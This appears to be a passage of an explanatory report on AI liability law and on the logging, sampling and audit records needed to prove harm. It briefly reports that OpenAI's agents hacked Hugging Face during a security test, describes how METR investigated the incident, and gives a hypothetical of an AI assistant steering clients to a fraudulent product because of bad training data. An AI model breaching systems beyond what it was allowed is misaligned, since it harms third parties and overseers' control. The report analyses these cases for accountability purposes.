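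Article 10 also helps a claimant who still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, perhaps because the system is very complex. If such a claimant shows that a defect, causation or both are likely, the court must presume them. This should help people harmed by machine-learning systems that even experts struggle to explain. But the same complexity can make it hard to show that a defect is likely, and courts have yet to decide how much evidence that requires.

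The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a rejected job applicant could not use it to claim lost wages.

### Organizations that only use the system

Claimants can use the directive against manufacturers and, in some cases, importers, distributors and other businesses in the supply chain. They cannot use it against a hospital, insurer or employer that merely uses a system. Such an organisation counts as a manufacturer, however, if it developed the system for its own use, presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the system, or substantially modified it. A hospital that built its own diagnostic software could therefore be liable.

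This also affects who must disclose evidence. Article 9 applies to the defendant, so a patient who sues the manufacturer can't use it to obtain logs that only the hospital holds. The patient could sue the hospital for negligence instead, but national law would then determine what the hospital had to disclose.

The Commission had proposed a second law for claims like these, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to preserve evidence and to disclose it, even before a lawsuit if the company had refused a request. Courts would have presumed that a defendant that disobeyed had breached its duty of care.

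The proposal would also have covered harm to companies, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. It was meant to address risks such as discrimination, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Under its presumption of causation, a court could have presumed that a company's fault influenced the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm, which is the hardest question in a case like the Raines'.

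According to Baker McKenzie, the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law. That July, a study for the European Parliament concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended liability without proof of fault, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. In December 2025, the Parliament's legal committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

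The dispute resumed in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Soares reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela pointed to the AI Act and the new product rules, and said national governments had shown "big reluctance" to adopt the directive. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

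Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. The Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers liable in many cases where software injures people. The case for another law is stronger for discrimination, financial losses and harm caused by deployers. Kokalari's reply does not address those claims, because the AI Act creates no general right to compensation.

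### American state rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but some states require deployers to keep or publish records. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, including the information a tool used and the results it produced. Rejected applicants generally have three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, so the data should outlast the deadline. Once an employer learns of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case ends. But the rule does not require a tool to record a score in the first place.

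Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. From January 2027, the new law will require deployers to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. After an unfavorable decision, deployers must explain the tool's role. For at least three years, they must also keep records showing that they complied. A copy of the notice might prove compliance without showing how the tool reached its result, so this requirement guarantees less evidence than California's rule does. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

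New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit, which compares selection rates by race and sex. An applicant can look in the audit for a disparity without suing, but the audit omits the individual records needed to check the calculation.

California also has a companion chatbot law that, from July 2027, will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like the referral count in the Raine case, this annual total will not show what else the chatbot told users or how many of them needed help.

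### A log deleted on time

Suppose a European ambulance service buys newly released software in late 2028 to rank emergency calls by urgency, which the law lists as a high-risk use. On 15 January 2029 a woman calls about chest pain. Her call ends up near the bottom of the queue, the ambulance takes 90 minutes, and she suffers permanent heart damage. Staff blame a busy night, so nobody reports an incident. The service keeps its logs for six months, and on 16 July its computers delete the log of her call.

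In October 2029 a cardiologist tells her that faster treatment would probably have prevented most of the damage, and her lawyer learns that the same software has ranked similar calls too low elsewhere. The Product Liability Directive gives her three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If that was October 2029, she has until October 2032. She sues the manufacturer in February 2030, seven months after the log disappeared.

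The manufacturer discloses its designs and test results but never had the log, and the ambulance service broke no retention rule if six months was appropriate for this kind of software. If a recording of the call and the ambulance's arrival time survive, the caller can prove what she said and how long she waited, but not whether the software ranked her call too low or a dispatcher moved it down.

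The court might still presume from the evidence of other calls that the software was defective, but the manufacturer could blame the dispatcher. If California's four-year rule for hiring data had applied, the ambulance service would have had to keep the log until January 2033, three months after the claimant's deadline to sue.

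## What a deployer's log must contain to settle a claim of harm

In the ambulance example, keeping the log longer would have helped the woman only if the log recorded the software's own ranking as well as her final place in the queue. Several researchers proposed in 2026 what such records should contain, but none has yet tested a proposal on real disputes. Their proposals focus on explaining single decisions. To find out how often a system causes harm, someone also has to re-examine a random sample of its decisions and compare them with decisions made without it.

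### Could a human have stopped the decision?

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out what a log must contain to settle a yes-or-no question about particular events. The log must label events in terms that match the legal category at issue, such as "protected health data" instead of "file 8812". It must also record the relation that decides the question, such as whether one message drew on information from another, or whether an employee had authority at the time of a decision.

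Suppose the question is whether a human could have intervened before an insurer denied a claim. A basic log might show that the software issued the denial at 2:14 p.m., that company rules permitted it, and that a nurse was assigned to the case. Janssen points out that the answer depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to stop the decision. The nurse could have intervened if she was able to overrule the software and had an hour to do so. But her name in the log does very little to show that she could have intervened if the denial letter went out four seconds after the software finished, or if only a manager could stop it.

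This criterion is close to true by definition, since nobody can answer a question from a log that omits the facts needed to answer it. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' logs already contain these facts. It is most useful before a company builds the log, because applying it requires the designers to list the questions a court might ask.

If the software automatically marks every case "human review completed", the company is recording its own legal defense as fact. It is safer to log plain facts, such as when a nurse opened the file and what she had permission to change, and let a court decide whether they amount to review. The court can also consider evidence outside the log, such as a staff manual, which may establish who had the authority to overrule the software.

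Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. The first panel gets a basic log, the second also gets the relations between events, and the third gets all of that plus the legal labels. If the experts with the basic log do as well as those with the full record, the criterion is wrong or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not recruited the panels, so there were no results. The criterion does not cover statistical questions, such as whether a system discriminates.

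### What an investigator can reach

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ties the strength of a conclusion to the material an investigator can obtain. With *white-box* access, an investigator has the model and its training data. *Grey-box* access covers material from the deployer, including logs, the instructions given to the model and the documents it used. With *black-box* access, an investigator sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

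One paper describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. A regulator with black-box access can show that the advice was bad, but can't tell whether the cause was a faulty model or a corrupted document it was reading, so its conclusion about the cause deserves low confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, tests the document and finds that it alone does not reproduce the behavior, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The provider traces the behavior to bad examples in the training data, a finding the paper rates as high confidence.

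By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model, and nobody outside the company can test the version that gave the advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model-version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. A product name in the log isn't enough, because a provider can change the model behind the name without telling anyone.

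Many deployers could not supply this link on their own. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to study hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They warn that the maker of the hiring system may lack the technical information it needs to prove it complies with the law, and that the employer may then struggle to oversee the system. An employer's contract could require a unique identifier for each model version and access to old versions for testing.

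The confidence ratings suit the imaginary case, but the paper does not validate its method on real investigations. A different question could also reverse the ranking. For example, a physician with the patient's chart could often tell whether a denial was wrong without access to nH Predict, but an investigator with all of its code could not tell without the patient's files.

### Replaying a decision

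Some newer systems reach a decision in several steps. An AI agent handling an insurance claim might search the medical file, summarize what it finds, look up a coverage rule and draft a recommendation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes finding which step caused a bad result by changing one step and replaying the ones after it.

AI models choose their words partly at random, so a replay may turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the change. In Mahale's simple four-step example, the second step, a search, is decisive and the first has no effect. If the replay makes new random choices, the first step looks exactly as important as the search, because replaying from the first step repeats the search too. If the replay reuses the original random choices, the useless steps correctly score zero. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In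 about one run in ten, the decisive search also scores zero, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out.

For a replay to work, the log must contain the order of the steps, the contents of each input and output, the exact model and computing setup, any outside information the system read, and the key that generated its random choices. Designers can easily save the key if they plan for it, but they can't recover it afterwards. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't replace these records, because outputs can still vary. In an experiment Mahale cites, one prompt at that setting produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts because the servers grouped requests differently as load changed. The most expensive item to record is the probability the model gave to each word it might have chosen. Leaving these probabilities out makes some estimates less precise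 but doesn't prevent them.

Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether companies' existing monitoring tools identify the steps that mattered, but had no live system to run it on. No provider has tried to follow the specification, and the cost estimates are reasoned guesses.

A replay also can't show how a person would have responded to a different output. An investigator could correct an error in a patient's data, rerun the software, and find that it would have projected 28 days of care instead of 14. To estimate what physicians would have done with the longer projection, the investigator needs records from many cases.

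### A log for a claims-denial tool

Suppose an insurer uses software to estimate when a patient will be ready to leave a rehabilitation center, and a physician then decides when to stop paying. The table shows what one entry in a useful log might contain.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Case 20417, linked to earlier reviews of the same stay | How many cases there were, without counting any twice |
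| Time | Estimate at 9:02, file opened at 9:40, decision at 9:52, letter sent at 16:00 | Whether anyone had time to change the result |
| Model version | Exact identifier and settings, and whether the tool was on | Which software to test |
| Inputs | A copy of the patient data that the software used | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
| Output | "Ready to leave 14 March", as the physician saw it | What the software projected |
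| Human action | Physician opened the therapy notes, had authority to extend payment, kept the date and gave a reason | Whether the physician could and did use their own judgment |
| Final decision | Payment ends 14 March | Whether the decision matched the projection |
| Later outcome | No appeal; patient fell at home and returned to hospital on 19 March | What happened to the patient |

The insurer should log every case, including approvals and cases where the tool was off. If it logs only denials, nobody can calculate a denial rate or compare decisions made with and without the tool. It should also store a copy of the inputs instead of a link to the patient's file, because staff will add notes to the file later and an investigator may mistake them for information the software had at the time.

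The human action is the hardest field to interpret. A physician who had a file open for twelve minutes had a chance to read it, but may have been away from the screen. A pattern across many cases is better evidence. As with UnitedHealth's medical directors, the key question is whether the physician regularly extended payment for patients who recovered more slowly than the software projected.

The insurer often won't know what happened to a patient after a denial, because the patient may pay for further care, switch insurers or die at home. It could match its cases to hospital and death records, or contact a random sample of patients. Appeals are a poor substitute for this outcome data because most patients never file one. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the denial was wrong, since some patients who were ready to leave still fall soon afterward.

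### Re-examining 400 denials

To estimate what share of the insurer's denials are wrong, independent physicians can re-examine a random sample of all its denials, whether or not patients appealed. If they judge 48 of 400 to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%. If the insurer issued 100,000 denials, roughly 8,800 to 15,200 of them were wrong. A sample of 400 would give about the same margin for an insurer with a million denials.

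This margin covers only sampling error and assumes that the physicians are always right. If they catch 90% of wrong denials but also object to 5% of correct ones, a true error rate of about 8% would produce the same 48 objections. Having two physicians read each file separately would show how often they disagree. The organizers should also mix in some approved cases and hide the original decisions, so that the physicians don't expect mistakes.

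Missing files can make the error rate more uncertain than a small sample would. If 40 of the 400 files are gone and the physicians find 48 errors in the other 360, the error rate in the full sample could be between 12% and 22%, depending on how many of the missing files contained errors. The insurer should not choose the sample. A regulator could draw the case numbers after the insurer has locked its log, so that staff can't alter the selected files first.

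A sample large enough for the whole insurer may be too small for a particular group. If 40 of the 400 patients had hip fractures, and the error rate among them was also 12%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The overall rate also can't establish whether a particular patient's denial was wrong, which requires reviewing that patient's file.

### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

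Physicians working without the software also deny care wrongly, so a 12% error rate among denials does not mean that the software caused the errors. The rate can also stay the same while the software does harm. Suppose that before the insurer introduced the software, it denied 100 of every 1,000 requests for continued payment, and 12 of those denials were wrong. With the software it denies 200, and 24 are wrong. The error rate is 12% both times, but twice as many patients lose care they should have had. A fair comparison therefore uses the number of wrong denials per 1,000 requests.

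The insurer could make that comparison by introducing the tool in stages. Suppose it has 40 regional offices and uses a lottery to pick 20 that start in January and 20 that start in July. The late starters are the comparison group from January to June. Both groups averaged 12 wrong denials per 1,000 requests the year before. During those six months, the offices with the tool average 24 and the others average 15, perhaps because Medicare changed a rule. The tool's estimated effect is therefore 9 extra wrong denials per 1,000 requests. Someone who compared only the early offices before and after would have blamed the tool for all 12 extra.

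Measuring an effect takes more reviews than measuring an error rate. Suppose the late starters denied 125 of every 1,000 requests and also had an error rate of 12%. If physicians re-examined 400 denials from each group, the estimated effect would be 9 wrongful denials per 1,000 requests, give or take about 7.5. With 1,600 denials from each group, the margin would fall to about 4. Differences between offices would widen both margins.

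The lottery prevents managers from starting with the offices where they expect the best results. But the insurer must not change staff or targets on the same schedule, or the comparison will have the same problem as UnitedHealth's figures from before and after 2019.

Once every office has the tool, the comparison group is gone. The insurer could keep a small one by still running the software on every case but hiding its projection from the physician in a randomly chosen 5%. If physicians deny care less often when they can't see the projection, seeing it must influence them. Physicians who have used the tool for years may have learned to make similar projections themselves, so the test could understate the effect.

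Even a well-measured effect might not be enough to prove an individual patient's claim. In this example, the tool accounts for 9 of every 24 wrong denials in the early offices, or about 38%, assuming it didn't also prevent some. A patient who had to prove that the tool probably caused their own denial would need more specific evidence, such as a note showing that the physician relied on the projection.

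### Protecting the log from changes

Staff could alter the log before anyone examines it. A *tamper-evident* log makes changes detectable with *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing even one letter of the data almost always produces a different code. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

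An insurer that controls the whole log could edit the March entry and then recalculate every hash after it. To guard against this, the insurer can send the latest hash each day to a regulator or another outside party, which can later use it to check that the insurer has not rewritten the log. The outside party can't read any patient's data from the hash.

None of this helps if the insurer entered false information or made no entry. Janssen stresses that a log can be intact and still lack the fact a court needs. An auditor can look for missing entries by checking a random sample of denial letters against the log.

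An independent organization could also hold a full copy. That would protect claimants if the insurer deleted its own copy or went out of business. But it would also give hackers a second set of medical records to steal, and an organization that the insurer pays might be reluctant to upset the insurer. The insurer could give an encrypted copy to one organization and the key to another, so that neither could read the records alone.

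### What outsiders may see

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' records. A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes the researchers' access (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice to examine more data. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end they had about 1,300, and had spoken at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts.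 They concluded that their set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

OpenAI also limited the investigation, which covered seven agreed questions and a period that OpenAI chose. The questions did not include how the behavior arose in training. The researchers could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

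In late July, METR had proposed much broader access for such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted investigators to have complete transcripts and staff interviews, which OpenAI largely provided. It also wanted them to run every model involved and search the training data, which the three researchers could not do.

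The researchers could not have read so many long transcripts by hand in six days, so they used one of OpenAI's own models to analyze them. METR took no payment but estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR warns that the model made errors and may have given an overly charitable picture of the agents. An injured patient could not count on being invited to investigate in this way, or on having the resources to do it.

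For research on patterns of harm, a regulator could approve researchers in advance and let them work on a secure computer that releases only totals. This would expose patients less than giving copies of the records to the lawyers in every lawsuit, because researchers looking for patterns rarely need names. The dispute over ChatGPT's logs raised a similar privacy concern. The researchers would still need a way to check that the insurer had given them every case. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but it does not cover an insurer's claims software.

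### Cost and surveillance

Physicians' time would probably cost more than storage. If each entry and its copied documents took up 5 megabytes, a million decisions a year would fill 5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If two physicians each reviewed 400 files, at an hour per file and $200 an hour, the review would cost $160,000. A national insurer could easily afford that, but a small clinic could not, so small deployers might pool their cases and share a review. A detailed replay log would be excessive for low-stakes uses, such as software that sorts office mail.

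A harder objection is that records give power to whoever designs and reads them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that record-keeping changes the work it is supposed to describe. It builds on Philip Agre's observation that organizations rearrange work into units a computer can track. If the claims software offers physicians a menu of five reasons for a denial, they will choose one of the five even when their real reason is not listed. Auditors may then treat the menu as an accurate account of how physicians decide.

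Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and 47 said their organizations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling", and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. The researchers recruited respondents online, and many had five years' experience or less, so the percentages may not apply to insurers.

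The concern about surveillance is legitimate, because managers could also use a log of how long physicians spend reading each file to make them read faster. The insurer could replace names with codes, and a law or union agreement could bar managers from using the log to set pay or discipline staff. The log should also include the targets and instructions that managers issued at the time. Otherwise an investigator might not see that the company had told physicians to keep the software's date, and might blame a physician who did.

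### Logs made for auditors and research never started

One respondent in the same survey had seen people change large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log would expose both changes, but it would not expose a physician who leaves each file open for ten minutes to look thorough or pastes the same careful-sounding reason into every denial. The random re-review is a better safeguard because outside physicians judge the decision from the patient's medical records, regardless of how careful it looks in the insurer's log.

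Companies may also respond to closer scrutiny by doing less voluntary research, as some of Meta's employees feared. METR knew that a damaging report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It says this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers of any investigation that depends on a company's goodwill should consider that pressure.

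A legal requirement to re-examine a random sample every year would remove much of this pressure. An insurer could not avoid evidence of its errors by not looking, and an insurer that looked would not seem worse than its competitors just because they hadn't looked. Companies would still have reason to avoid other studies, and a law can only require them to measure the harms that its drafters thought of.
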